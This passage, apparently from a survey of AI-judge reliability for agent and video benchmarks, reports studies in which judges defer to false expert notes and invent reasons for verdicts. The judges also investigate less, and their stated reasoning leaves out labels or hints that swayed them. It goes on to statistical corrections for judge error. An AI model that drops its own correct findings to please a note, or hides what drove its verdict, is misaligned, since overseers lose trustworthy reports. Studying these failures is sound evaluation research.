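The prompt for an agent grader often contains an earlier opinion on the work, such as a reviewer's comment or the result of a cheaper first check. *Grounded but Not Immune* (Brown, Pahwa et al., 2026) tested whether four judges that could run code, query databases and inspect files would use the evidence to correct a false opinion. The study again covers software and research agents, not video.

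The five datasets were the file, database and web-research tasks of AJ-Bench, repairs to real software from SWE-Bench Verified, and command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.0. Programs supplied the correct verdicts. In the control arm, each judge graded each attempt three times without a note, and the majority counted as its verdict. In the other arm, it graded the attempt three more times with a one-sentence note that a domain expert had already reviewed the work and was confident of the opposite verdict. The note described requirements as unmet if the judge had passed the attempt, and as all met if the judge had failed it.

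| Judge | Accuracy without note | Correct verdicts overturned | Wrong verdicts corrected | Accuracy with false notes only | Accuracy with notes on every item |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.3% | 287 of 747 (38%) | 150 of 232 | 47.0% | 62.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 70.5% | 196 of 691 (28%) | 120 of 289 | 50.5% | 62.8% |
| Qwen3-235B | 72.1% | 169 of 707 (24%) | 126 of 273 | 54.9% | 67.8% |
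| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 74.7% | 78 of 731 (11%) | 81 of 247 | 66.8% | 75.1% |

The most accurate judge became the least accurate when it received false notes. Sonnet's low rate of overturned verdicts partly reflects the choice of data. Sonnet had produced the attempts in SWE-Bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, and Brown and colleagues suspect some self-preference there. On the three AJ-Bench datasets alone, false notes overturned 21% of Sonnet's correct verdicts, 22% of GPT-OSS's, 40% of Opus's and 41% of Qwen's.

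The control arm shows what each judge concluded without the note, but not how many majority verdicts would change if the judging were simply repeated. A second control arm would have measured that. Chance can hardly explain a rate of 38%, but it may account for part of the effect of the weaker note, which overturned 8% of correct verdicts. In that version, someone admits to having only skimmed the work and thinks the agent might not have finished.

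The wording of the note had a large effect. In a separate test, Sonnet marked which types of error a failed attempt contained, and the note named every type on the list. When the note stated as fact that the errors were present, Sonnet marked 46% to 65% of the types it had previously left unmarked. When the note was only a request to check for them, Sonnet marked 22% to 24%. A note from a domain expert was about twice as effective as one from an earlier language-model judge.

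#### Three ways to fail

A panel of three models compared each judge's records with and without the note, and sorted the harmful reversals into three kinds.

- In over-trust, the judge gathers the same evidence, reaches the correct conclusion, and then gives the verdict in the note. One judge confirmed that all 200 customer records had reached a database, wrote that it would defer to the expert, and failed the attempt.
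- In hallucination, it makes up a reason. One judge found every file in the right folder, then claimed that the agent had worked in a backup folder that wouldn't count.
- In under-investigation, it stops early. An agent had analyzed a 12-row table of its own invention instead of a company database with about 300,000 employees. Without a note, the judge made 30 tool calls and discovered this. Told that the work was complete, it made 11 calls, never opened the real tables, and gave 95 out of 100.

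Over-trust accounted for 67% to 75% of the harmful reversals by the two Claude judges. The open models' failures were spread more evenly across the three kinds. The panel is only moderately reliable. Three people sorted 97 of the reversals by hand and agreed with the panel on 74% of them. They found 9 hallucinations where the panel found 26. They also assigned more cases to over-trust than the panel did, so the main finding still holds.

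#### Why more investigation didn't help

In runs with more steps, harmful reversals were more common for Opus and Sonnet (correlations of 0.21 and 0.23) and less common for the two open models. This doesn't prove that investigating more makes the Claude judges more prone to harmful reversals, because Brown and colleagues didn't assign the number of steps. Ambiguous attempts probably require more steps and are also easier to argue either way. A note that contradicts the judge's first findings could also lead to extra checks.

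Over-trust is enough to explain why the extra steps gave no protection. More checks make a judge more likely to find the truth, but these judges had usually found it already. The note made them less likely to reach the right verdict from a true finding, and a twelfth query confirming the 200 records does not correct that.

#### What the remedies cost

Brown and colleagues tried four remedies on Sonnet. Before any remedy, the note overturned 18% of correct verdicts in this test, compared with 11% in the earlier table, so only the changes are informative. The last column gives the estimated net effect on 1,000 verdicts, assuming that 750 were initially correct and all 1,000 received an opposing note.

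| Remedy | Correct verdicts overturned | Wrong verdicts corrected | Net change in correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18% | 30% | −60 |
| One line warning that earlier reviews may be unreliable | 5% | 12% | −8 |
| A checklist that requires evidence for each requirement | 16% | 19% | −73 |
| Guidelines drawn from the judge's past runs | 8% | 13% | −28 |
| A second pass that checks whether each "fail" cites an observed fault | 16% | 29% | −48 |

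Brown and colleagues stress that the successful remedies also remove useful corrections. The warning line cut those from 30% to 12%, a larger drop in percentage points than the drop in harm. The warning is still clearly worthwhile, because a judge that is right three times out of four has far more correct verdicts to lose than wrong ones to fix. Only about a third of the corrections came from better investigation anyway, and in many of the rest the judge deferred to a note that happened to be right. The warning may do less well in practice, because it was written to counter a known kind of note.

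A benchmark maker can avoid most of the problem by leaving outside opinions out of the prompt, but keeping out the grader's own intermediate opinions is harder. In AxE Bench, the VLM sees its earlier draft when it revises a timeline, and in RoboGaze, the critic receives a specialist's claim that there is a fault. The critic doesn't accept every such claim, since it removes most of the specialists' false alarms. A direct test would be to give the critic invented faults and count how many it accepts.

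### Bias in judging video

*WFM-Eval* (Khose, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) asked VLMs whether generated robot videos showed the completed task, and compared their answers with human labels on 468 videos. The best judge, Kimi-K2.5, was right 74.4% of the time, with an F1 score of 69.5%. Qwen3-VL and InternVL3.5-14B passed too many videos, and Qwen2.5-VL failed too many. Combining the judges didn't solve the problem.

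Opposite biases can cancel in the average pass rate, but they don't cancel in the differences between models, which a benchmark needs. Suppose a lenient judge passes every good clip and 60% of bad ones, while a severe judge passes 40% of good clips and no bad ones. If 80% of model A's clips are good and 20% of model B's are, the true gap is 60 percentage points. Each judge's pass rates show a gap of only 24 points, and averaging the two judges leaves it at 24.

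| | Model A | Model B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| True share of good clips | 80% | 20% | 60 points |
| Lenient judge | 92% | 68% | 24 points |
| Severe judge | 32% | 8% | 24 points |
| Average of both | 62% | 38% | 24 points |

The average over both models is now exactly right (50%), but the gap is as small as before. Averaging cancels the judges' opposite pass marks, but it doesn't help separate good clips from bad ones, which neither judge does well.

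Khose and colleagues used a more mechanical score. A VLM called Molmo marks the position of each object in every frame, and a program counts objects that appear, vanish, drift or jump when they don't in the real video. By this score, Cosmos Predict2 was the best of five world models on a dataset of humanoid robots and the worst on a dataset of two-armed robots in kitchens. HunyuanVideo 1.5 ranked third on the humanoid dataset and first on the kitchen dataset.

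Khose and colleagues attribute this reversal to Predict2's specialized training, which helps on familiar scenes and hurts on others. But Molmo may also lose track of objects more often in cluttered kitchens, and a detector that fails more on one model's style of video would produce the same pattern. Human labels for a sample of the reported disappearances would show how much of the reversal is real. As a partial check, the team trained robot policies with Predict2 and its successor, Predict2.5. Predict2 led by 8.75 percentage points, consistent with its better object score on the humanoid data. This comparison covers only one pair of models on a third set of tasks, so it is weak evidence about the kitchen results.

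Presentation can bias a VLM's verdict even when the events stay the same. *GridWM-Judge* uses simple grid worlds in which a program can check whether an agent succeeded. It shows the agent's path as a storyboard, then changes the wording of the question, the order of the evidence or the way the scene is drawn. Such edits changed the verdicts of the 13 VLMs tested. VLMs that were better at predicting the next step weren't reliably more stable, and under some edits they were less stable. Weak models often gave nearly the same verdict to everything, regardless of the edits, so stability is useful only together with accuracy. These worlds are far simpler than generated video, but the same test would be easy to run on the hovering push by changing the color of the mug or the table.

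A grader can consistently miss particular types of fault. Diao and colleagues planted defects in finished videos and gave them to Gemini 4 Argon without mentioning the changes. The model reported black frames, blur and frozen pictures in all 15 videos with each defect. It never reported sound that was 0.5 or 1.5 seconds late, and it often praised the synchronization. If one system tends to produce late sound, this judge will overrate it however many times it repeats the grading.

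### Human raters and fixed metrics are biased too

People also chose the longer answer in 60.2% of Mikhailov and colleagues' comparisons, and some of that may be bias. On most criteria, they chose the answer labeled A 58% to 64% of the time, which could reflect position bias or mean that better models came first more often. The annotators' standards also varied. The French annotators called 95.1% of pairs equally natural and the Hindi annotators 2.5%, a difference that the answers alone are unlikely to explain. Fixed metrics also have lasting biases, such as FVD's weakness on motion.

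Testers can probe a model grader far more thoroughly than a human one. Brown and colleagues ran about 70,000 gradings, and each judge could assess the same attempt with and without a note, with no memory of the earlier run. A person who has already graded a clip can't grade it afresh. Testers can also change one detail at a time, which is how Brown and colleagues separated the effect of a note's wording from that of its source.

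Probing a model finds only the biases that someone thinks to test for, and a new version of the model may have different ones. A benchmark that relies on one model applies that model's bias to every clip, whereas the biases of a group of people vary. Adding more models restores only some of that variety. The five best judges in *PRIMEAPE* agreed with each other (kappa 0.46) more than with people (0.28), and in 8.9% of comparisons all five gave the same verdict and people gave a different one. In more than half of those cases, the models picked a winner where people saw a tie.

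## Whether a reasoning trace justifies the score

A biased score would do less harm if readers could see how the grader reached it. Chen and colleagues defend HarnessEval-W on this ground, holding that a score is trustworthy because of the reasoning behind it. Hua, Jiao and Song (2025), in *Comparison of Scoring Rationales Between Large Language Models and Human Raters*, similarly argue that language models grade essays more transparently than older scoring software because they can give reasons for their marks.

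Reasons can justify a score by supporting it, so that anyone who accepts the reasons should accept the score. They can also justify it by being what actually produced it, which researchers call faithfulness. If a grader passes a clip because a famous company made it, but lists true facts about the mug in it as the reasons, those reasons support the score but aren't faithful. A grader that fails a clip because it mistook a shadow for a gap, and reports the gap, gives a faithful reason that is false.

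### Three layers of a trace

A trace mixes material that outsiders can check with material that they can't. For the hovering push, it might contain these three layers:

| Layer | Example | How an outsider can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded tool output | In frame 41, the tracker puts the gripper's edge at pixel 212 and the mug's at pixel 219 | Run the tracker again on the same frame |
| Intermediate finding | The gripper doesn't touch the mug | Look at the frame |
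| Stated reason | The clip fails because nothing pushed the mug | Change the evidence, grade again and see whether the verdict changes |

Stated reasons are the hardest to check because the grader may have written them to fit a verdict it had already reached.

Some video graders try to separate the layers. AxE Bench, by Xu and colleagues, cites times in the video, which makes its findings easy to compare with the frames. *VAHBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that produce long videos, uses a language model to turn the agents' logs into structured statements with excerpts attached, but doesn't let that model assign scores. It also scores the video separately from the record of the work, because an agent can deliver a good video and still describe its own work inaccurately.

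For interactive world models, *Video Generation Meets Agent Harness* (2026) recommends recording the action a tester requested, the control actually sent, and the observation that came back. Without these records, if a mug doesn't move, it is unclear whether the model failed to respond to the push command or never received it.

The layers are easy to confuse when the whole trace is plain text. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) describes a model that was given a trigonometry problem and a hint that the answer was 4. An analysis of the model's internal computation found that it had worked backward from the hint, producing an intermediate value of 0.8 to make the result 4. A grader could invent a 7-pixel gap in the same way, so only the tool's own log shows that a measurement took place.

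### What models leave out

In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI judges mention irrelevant labels that change their verdicts. Six models compared pairs of answers or stories and gave a short reason for each choice. Each text carried an invented label, such as a date of 1950 or 2025, and the team then swapped the labels within each pair.

On factual answers, GPT-4o chose the first answer 30 percentage points more often when it was labeled with the newer date. Claude 3 Haiku did so 71 points more often on stories. Neither model mentioned the dates in its reasons. Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3 235B mentioned them in 46% and 57% of their reasons on factual answers, but in 0% and 5% on stories, although the labels still affected their choices.

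These judges are fairly old, and a concise reason has little room for every influence. Models that write out long reasoning do better. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, gave 12 open reasoning models 498 multiple-choice questions, with and without hints that pointed to a wrong answer. The models switched to the hinted answer 10,276 times, and in 69.7% of those cases a judge model found that the reasoning acknowledged the hint. The rate ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across models. It also depended on the hint:

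| Source of the hinted answer | Reasoning acknowledged the hint |
|---|---|
| The model's own supposed earlier answer | 35.5% |
| A professor's opinion | 53.9% |
| An answer key in the question's metadata | 69.9% |
| The automated grading system | 77.7% |
| Unauthorized access to the answer key | 79.4% |

The lowest rate is the most worrying for agent graders, because some of them revise their own drafts. If a draft influences the final verdict, the trace may well not mention it.

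These rates are uncertain. Young's other method of classifying the same cases gave 82.6% instead of 69.7%. An earlier study had found 39% for DeepSeek-R1, while Young found 74.8%, probably in part because Young's hints were more explicit. Young also ran each question only once without a hint, so some changes of answer may have been due to chance, which would make the models look less faithful than they are.

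A benchmark that publishes only the grader's final explanation leaves out much of what influenced the verdict. By a rougher keyword count, the hint appeared in about 87.5% of the models' working but only 28.6% of their final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, it appeared in 93% of the working and none of the final answers. Young suspects that the models suppress the information, but a short final answer naturally omits most of the working.

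*On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026) took 128 answers and replaced the reasoning behind each with reasoning of similar length from other questions. For every model tested, the probability of the original answer fell on average. The models therefore use their written reasoning, but this doesn't show that the reasoning includes everything they use.

People's explanations can also omit what influenced their decisions. *Judge AI* (2026) revisits an experiment in which sympathy for a party seemingly influenced 31 human judges. None of the explanations it examined mentioned sympathy, and in three cases a judge's decision contradicted their own reasoning.

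### Reasons that follow a label

Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, tried to separate the effect of labels from the effect of quality. For each document in their main tests, one language model wrote two summaries that differed only in wording. Five small open judges then compared the pair under five conditions:

- with no labels
- with one summary labeled as a language model's work and the other as the work of older software
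- with those labels swapped
- with meaningless badges
- with swapped labels that were then corrected

The team also compared three ways of judging. In the simplest, the judge gave a verdict and a short explanation. In another, it considered accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency before deciding. In the strictest, it first wrote notes with quoted passages, which it couldn't edit afterward, and then scored the summaries from those notes alone. The ranges below cover the five judges:

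| Way of judging | Ties without labels | Ties with labels | Verdicts changed after the correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct verdict | 0% | 0% | 76–85% |
| Criteria first | 71–84% | 8–22% | 76–82% |
| Locked evidence first | 82–94% | 83–93% | 5–22% |

A tie was usually the right answer: of 100 pairs checked by two people, one called 94 ties and the other 92. Asking judges to consider criteria first worked well because they mostly called ties, but when labels appeared, most of those ties turned into preferences. Locked evidence gave a lot of protection against this shift, compared with little from a rubric alone.

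Locking may look better on these near-identical summaries than it would elsewhere, because a judge that answered "tie" to everything would also do well on them. Such a judge would be useless for ranking video models, so the procedure needs a test on pairs that differ in quality. Tapwal and colleagues also report no confidence intervals.

It's also unclear whether the judges were following the labels. When giving direct verdicts, Mistral and Zephyr chose the same summary in all 1,000 comparisons, whether the labels were in their original order or swapped. Yet after the correction, Mistral changed 76% of its verdicts and Zephyr 82%, moving away from the summary they chose when they had the original labels from the start. The correction itself may have prompted the changes, whatever the labels were, which would still be a serious fault in a grader.

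Tapwal and colleagues report that explanations differed by an average distance of 0.75 to 0.81, on a scale from 0 to 1, even when the verdict stayed the same. I doubt these figures. Their formula is $(1-\cos)/2$, so the distances imply cosines between −0.50 and −0.62. A cosine of 0 means no similarity, and two explanations of the same verdict on the same summaries should score well above that. Their test with padded summaries gave more believable distances of 0.14 to 0.18 for direct verdicts and 0.08 to 0.11 with locked evidence.

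### The right error and the wrong mark

A trace can describe a fault correctly and still come with the wrong score. In *RealMath-Eval* (Mao, Xu and colleagues, 2026), four language models graded 224 high-school students' answers to 14 mathematics problems. Each model received a reference solution with a marking scheme, analyzed the student's steps, and then gave a mark.

No judge matched the expert's mark on more than 38% of answers, and between 26% and 49% of the marks were off by at least two points. The task was clear enough for people to agree on, since a second person who graded 50 of the answers gave the same mark as the expert on 82% of them and was never off by two points.

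In one case, a student replaced $2\sin x\cos x$ with $2\sin 2x$ instead of $\sin 2x$. Gemini 3 Pro identified this as a major error but gave the student 11 points out of 14, because the later steps followed logically from the mistake. The expert gave 2. In another case, Gemini identified an unproved general claim and an error in a sum, but gave 10 points where the expert gave 5.

Mao and colleagues selected these cases as illustrations, so they don't show how often this happens. But when the team classified 64 of Gemini's larger disagreements with the expert, the most common type (26 cases) concerned how many marks to deduct for an error. Gemini's reasons may have been faithful. Many teachers give credit for correct work after an early slip, but this marking scheme didn't. Asking the judge to verify the steps first raised the share of marks that were off by two or more from 28.7% to 34.8%.

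Other studies have also found only a loose connection between good reasons and good scores. In *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026), an AI judge's scores correlated with human scores at 0.84, but the judge often cited different good behaviors than the humans did (an F1 of 0.69). On 30 essays, Hua and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet's reasons resembled a human rater's slightly more when their scores differed by one point than when they matched. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), a small study of human-rights cases, found that the quality of a model's written reasoning was almost unrelated to whether it had predicted the court's decision.

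### Tests that a reader can run

The easiest test is to recompute the total from the sub-answers. AxE Bench has a formula for this, but HarnessEval-W doesn't, so its readers could instead look for clips with the same sub-answers but different scores. Such clips would mean that something other than those answers affected the result. Recomputing the total can't catch a bad mark for a correctly described fault. Gemini's 10 points for the second student would pass, because they were the sum of 6 and 4.

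A reader with access to the grader can also change one piece of evidence and see whether the verdict changes. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) uses this method to test explanations of model behavior. One proposed explanation was that a model had misread a short program because the names "max" and "min" misled it. After they were renamed "a" and "b", the error appeared in 1 of 30 responses, down from 26.

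For the hovering push, the tester could replace the frames that show a gap with frames that show contact. Replacing evidence is more informative than deleting it, because the evidence left after a deletion may still support the same verdict. Each version needs repeated runs. With 30 runs of each, a drop in the failure rate from 80% to 50% has a 95% margin of error of about 23 percentage points, so much smaller drops would be hard to distinguish from chance.

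Another test is to give a second grader the trace without the video or the score. If the second grader gives a very different score, the written findings don't support the original score. Agreement is weaker evidence, because even models from different companies tend to make the same mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) collected 84 cases in which another kind of automatic grader was confidently wrong. Language-model judges gave the same wrong answer in 96% of their verdicts, compared with 50.3% expected by chance.

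The last test is to compare the times cited in the trace with the video frames. It takes the most human effort, but it is the only one of the four that checks the trace against the video.

#### A wrong leaf in a tidy tree

The invented collision clip from earlier, in which the mug starts to slide at frame 48 but the ball only reaches it at frame 52, shows how these tests can differ. Suppose the grader misses the early movement and produces the following tree, in which each "yes" earns the points shown:

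| Sub-question | Points | Evidence cited | Sub-answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the ball reach the mug? | 2 | The tracked outlines meet at frame 52 | Yes |
| Does the mug stay still until then? | 3 | The mug is in the same place in frames 40 and 46 | Yes (wrong) |
| Do the speeds change as they should? | 2 | By frame 56 the ball has slowed and the mug is moving | Yes |
| Do both objects keep their shape? | 2 | The mug's handle is thicker in frame 60 | No |
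| Does the camera stay still? | 1 | The estimated camera movement is almost zero | Yes |

The grader gives a total of 8 out of 10, but the correct total is 5. Its stated reason is that the ball hits the mug and drives it away, with a small fault in the handle. Deducting points for the handle makes the grader look careful.

| Test | Result | Finds the error? |
|---|---|---|
| Recompute the total | 2 + 3 + 2 + 0 + 1 = 8 | No |
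| Have a second grader score the trace alone | 8 again | No |
| Replace frame 46 with one in which the mug has moved | The sub-answer becomes "no" and the total drops to 5 | No |
| Look at the cited frames | The mug is indeed in the same place | No |
| Look at every frame up to the contact | The mug slides from frame 48 | Yes |
| Read the tracker's saved positions | The mug moves 14 pixels between frames 48 and 52 | Yes |

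The replacement test shows that the grader uses its evidence, but not that the evidence is sufficient. The cited frames are genuine, but they stop six frames before the contact, and the mug moves in that interval. Someone checking a timestamp should therefore also look at the frames that could prove the claim false.

### Whether reasons help reviewers

A human reviewer would need to notice that interval, and written reasons may make this less likely. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) found that reasoning traces and explanations led people to accept more of a model's answers. People who saw a trace judged 64.5% of the answers correct, and 41.9% of the answers they accepted were wrong. The study had only 25 participants per condition, and the 41.9% depends partly on how many wrong answers the test contained.

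Other studies suggest that explanations persuade people without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), people with no experience of AI who read a text explanation switched to the AI's answer 76.7% of the time when it was right and 73.3% when it was wrong. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) found that explanations made people rely on the AI more, largely when it was wrong, with no clear change in their accuracy.

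Reviewers can accept a wrong answer without being confident in it. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) describes a question that three people working alone answered correctly, with 50% to 75% confidence. Three others saw AI-written arguments for both answers and all chose the wrong one, with 25% to 50% confidence. This is a hand-picked case, but a benchmark that recorded only verdicts would show the second group as unanimous and leave out their low confidence.

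The form of the explanation seems to matter. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), people assessing tutoring decisions relied significantly more on wrong suggestions when they were shown written reasoning, while highlighting the relevant passages had no notable effect. For a video benchmark, this supports showing reviewers the frames and measurements first and the grader's reasons later, if at all.

A more faithful explanation isn't necessarily more useful to a reviewer. *Interpreting LLM-as-a-Judge Policies via Verifiable Global Explanations* (2025) summarized a judge's behavior as a set of highly faithful rules, but people struggled to follow them. Users rated the explanations significantly more useful than those from an older method, yet their understanding of the judge improved only marginally.

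None of these results comes from graded world-model videos, but the design of *EduPanel* (2026) would suit them. Twelve experts rate 12 teaching videos, then rate them again after seeing an AI judge's scores and reasons. Up to three scores per video are deliberately wrong, which makes it possible to measure how often experts catch a wrong score and how often they reject a right one. A benchmark maker could do the same by changing individual leaves in evidence trees.

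### What an unfaithful trace is good for

A trace can be more accurate than its score. In most of the harmful reversals that Brown and colleagues found in the two Claude judges, the judge had reached the correct conclusion before deferring to a false note. Someone who graded those attempts from the recorded findings would have scored them correctly. Likewise, a teacher who disagrees with Gemini's 11 points can keep its description of the error and change the deduction.

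A trace also gives a skeptic something specific to disprove. A skeptic given only a score of 8 has to grade the whole clip again, but one who has the tree above can go straight to the claim that the mug stayed still and check a dozen frames. If the claim is false, the score needs correcting, whether or not the grader relied on it. A trace with no visible errors doesn't guarantee that the score is right, though, because it may omit a label or a draft that decided the verdict.

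A trace that mentions no such influence is more reassuring if the grader usually mentions them when they affect its verdict. Suppose a label sways 30 of 100 verdicts, and the grader mentions the label only in those cases. If it does so in 70% of them, a reader can identify 21 of the 30, and 9 of the other 79 verdicts (11%) are still affected. If the grader never mentions the label, like most of the judges in Marioriyad and colleagues' study, a reader can't identify any of the 30 from the traces.

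## Correcting scores for grader error and keeping a record others can check

Finding wrong verdicts by reading traces is slow because it catches them one at a time. A benchmark's headline score is an average, so its maker can correct it without finding every wrong verdict. The maker only needs to know how often the grader makes each kind of mistake, which people can estimate by labeling a sample of the clips.

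### From the observed pass rate to the true one

The correction needs two rates. Sensitivity (Se) is the share of good outputs that the grader passes, and specificity (Sp) is the share of bad outputs that it fails. If a share $\theta$ of the outputs is good, the observed pass rate $p$ is a mixture of deserved and undeserved passes:

$$p = \theta\,\text{Se} + (1-\theta)(1-\text{Sp})$$

Solving for $\theta$ gives the true rate:

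$$\theta = \frac{p + \text{Sp} - 1}{\text{Se} + \text{Sp} - 1}$$

Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 for estimating how common a condition is using an imperfect screening test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) recommend it for model judges in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*.

Suppose a grader passes 55% of a video model's rollouts, with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.8. The corrected rate is 0.35/0.7, or 50%. A second model also gets 55%, but its faults are harder to see, so the grader's specificity on its clips is only 0.7. Its corrected rate is 0.25/0.6, or about 42%, which is 8 points lower than the first model's.

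False passes matter most when few clips are good. In *What-If World*, the judge passed about 25% of pairs on whether the two outcomes differed correctly. Cai and colleagues don't report the judge's sensitivity or specificity on that question. If they were 0.9 and 0.8, the true pass rate would be about 7%, and roughly three in four of the judge's passes would be wrong.

Mistakes by the people who labeled the sample also carry over into the corrected score. If they miss a one-centimeter gap between the gripper and the mug, the formula estimates how many clips people would pass rather than how many are physically correct.

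### Why each model needs its own error rates

It is tempting to measure the error rates on one model's clips and use them for the whole leaderboard. With shared rates, the corrected gap between models A and B is

$$\theta_A - \theta_B = \frac{p_A - p_B}{\text{Se} + \text{Sp} - 1}$$

Statisticians call the denominator Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that passes good and bad clips equally often. A shared correction divides every gap between models by the same positive number, so it widens the gaps without changing any model's rank, which makes a wrong order look more certain.

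Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found this on biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a text benchmark with an answer key. Gemma 3 12B was truly 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but the judge, Mistral Large, had a J of 0.38 on Qwen's answers and only 0.09 on Gemma's.

| Method | Gemma's estimated lead (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Raw judge scores | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
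| Correction with shared error rates | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Correction with separate error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++ with separate labels (explained below) | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The shared correction divides the raw gap by Qwen's J (−12.7/0.38 is about −33), so it took a wrong answer and more than doubled its error. Using separate error rates removed the false confidence but left an interval too wide to use. PPI++ got the direction right but overstated the lead.

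Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model and the difference between the two values, with intervals. These numbers can signal a problem with a comparison, but they can't establish that it is sound. On mathematics questions, where the two models nearly tied (+0.3 points), the interval for the difference in J included zero, yet the shared correction put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with an interval that excluded a tie.

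Even a grader that usually agrees with people can misrank models. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) point out in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that a grader with an agreement rate of $r$ can overrate or underrate a model by as much as $1-r$. At 85% agreement, two models' raw scores would have to differ by more than 30 points to guarantee that their order is correct. This worst case assumes that all the errors help one model and hurt the other, but the top models on a leaderboard are often only a few points apart.

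A benchmark maker should therefore label clips from every model. Collecting 200 labels for each of the 18 world models in HarnessEval-W would require 3,600 in total. Kong and colleagues' annotators needed about two minutes per rating of driving videos, and at that pace the work would take around 120 hours.

### What a correction costs in precision

A corrected score is less biased than a raw one but more uncertain, because the error rates are themselves estimates. Lee and colleagues give the variance for $n$ graded clips and a labeled sample with $m_1$ good and $m_0$ bad clips:

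$$\text{Var}(\hat\theta) \approx \frac{1}{J^2}\left[\frac{p(1-p)}{n} + \frac{(1-\theta)^2\,\text{Sp}(1-\text{Sp})}{m_0} + \frac{\theta^2\,\text{Se}(1-\text{Se})}{m_1}\right]$$

With 330 graded clips and 100 labeled clips of each kind, the first model in the example has a corrected score of 50%, with a margin of error of 10 points, and the second has a corrected score of 42%, with a margin of 13. The margin on the difference is about 17 points, so this sample is too small to show that the 8-point gap is real. The first model's raw score of 55% has a margin of only 5 points, but it is 5 points too high.

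Lee and colleagues tested the correction on Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two answers. Across six models, the intervals contained the true win rate 95% to 99% of the time, but they were 18 to 27 points wide. The paper also gives an example in which about 200 labels are enough for an interval narrower than 10 points, but the corrected rate in that example is zero, so much of the interval falls below zero and is cut off. If half the outputs were good, the variance formula would give an interval about 18 points wide with the same grader and labels.

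To choose labels well, Lee and colleagues start with about ten each for good and bad clips, then spend the rest of the budget where the uncertainty is greater. When the grader passes only a quarter of the clips and is twice as likely to misjudge a bad clip as a good one, they would label about four bad clips for each good one.

#### Prediction-powered inference

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, take a simpler route that needs no error rates. They measure how far the grader is off on the labeled clips, on average, and subtract that from its average on the rest. With grader verdicts $g$ and human labels $h$, each 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, the estimate is

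$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} g_i - \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}(g_j - h_j)$$

where the first sum covers the $N$ unlabeled clips and the second covers the $m$ labeled ones. If the grader passes 55% of the unlabeled clips, and on the labeled ones it passes 54% where people pass 49%, the estimate is 55 − 5 = 50%.

A poor grader can make this estimate noisier than one based on the human labels alone. *PPI++* (2023) therefore refines this method by multiplying the grader's contribution by a weight chosen to minimize the estimate's variance. As the grader gets worse, the weight falls toward zero and the estimate approaches the one based on the human labels alone.

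*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compares these methods and derives their variances. The table applies its formulas to the first model in the example, with a true rate of 50% and 200 randomly chosen clips with human labels.

| Method | Margin with 330 more graded clips | Margin with unlimited graded clips |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 6.9 points | 6.9 points |
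| Sensitivity and specificity correction | 10.4 points | 7.0 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | 7.6 points | 5.3 points |
| PPI++ | 5.8 points | 4.9 points |

Here the sensitivity and specificity correction never does better than the 200 human labels alone, because it uses those labels only to estimate the grader's error rates, although they are also a direct sample of the pass rate. Lee and colleagues calculated that when sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be above about 85% for their correction to do better than human labels alone, even in the most favorable case. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena was good enough, but GPT-4.1-mini was good enough on AlpacaEval, an easier set of comparisons.

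Because the sensitivity and specificity correction ignores the pass rate in the labeled sample, it still works when that rate differs from the new run's, provided the grader's error rates haven't changed. Suppose the labels come from an older benchmark run in which only 25% of the clips were good. The grader would pass 37.5% of those clips, so prediction-powered inference would subtract 12.5 points and arrive at 42.5% instead of 50%. The sensitivity and specificity correction would still give 50%. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) instead builds the error rates into the estimate itself through constrained maximum likelihood.

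For a video benchmark, the easiest solution is to draw the labeled clips at random from the same run, separately for each model, and use PPI++. The standard formulas also assume that earlier results don't affect which clips people label next. A benchmark maker who wants to add labels where two models' scores are close needs a method built for that, such as the one in *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026).

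### How many labels a grader can save

Extra grader verdicts soon stop helping, because they can't reveal how the grader's errors are distributed. Dorner and colleagues proved that, with a random labeled sample and yes-or-no verdicts, no unbiased method can make each human label worth more than

$$\frac{1}{1-\rho^2}$$

labels, where $\rho$ is the correlation between the grader's verdicts and the human ones. In the running example, $\rho^2$ is about 0.495. The 200 labels are then worth at most about 396, even with a million graded clips.

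Their main result, which concerns strong models, is that the factor can't exceed two if the grader agrees with people no more often than the model under test succeeds. Suppose 90% of a model's clips are good and the grader judges 90% of all the clips correctly. At worst, the grader passes everything, which gives it 90% agreement but provides no information. At best, it catches every bad clip and its only errors are failing good ones. Half the clips it fails are then good, and the factor is only 1.8.

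The limit doesn't yet apply to most video world models, because they fail often. Recognizing that a mug moved too early is also easier than generating a clip in which it moves correctly. A grader with sensitivity and specificity of 0.95 would make each human label worth about five for a model that succeeds half the time. As video models improve, though, their success rates may exceed the grader's rate of agreement with people, and the limit of two would then apply.

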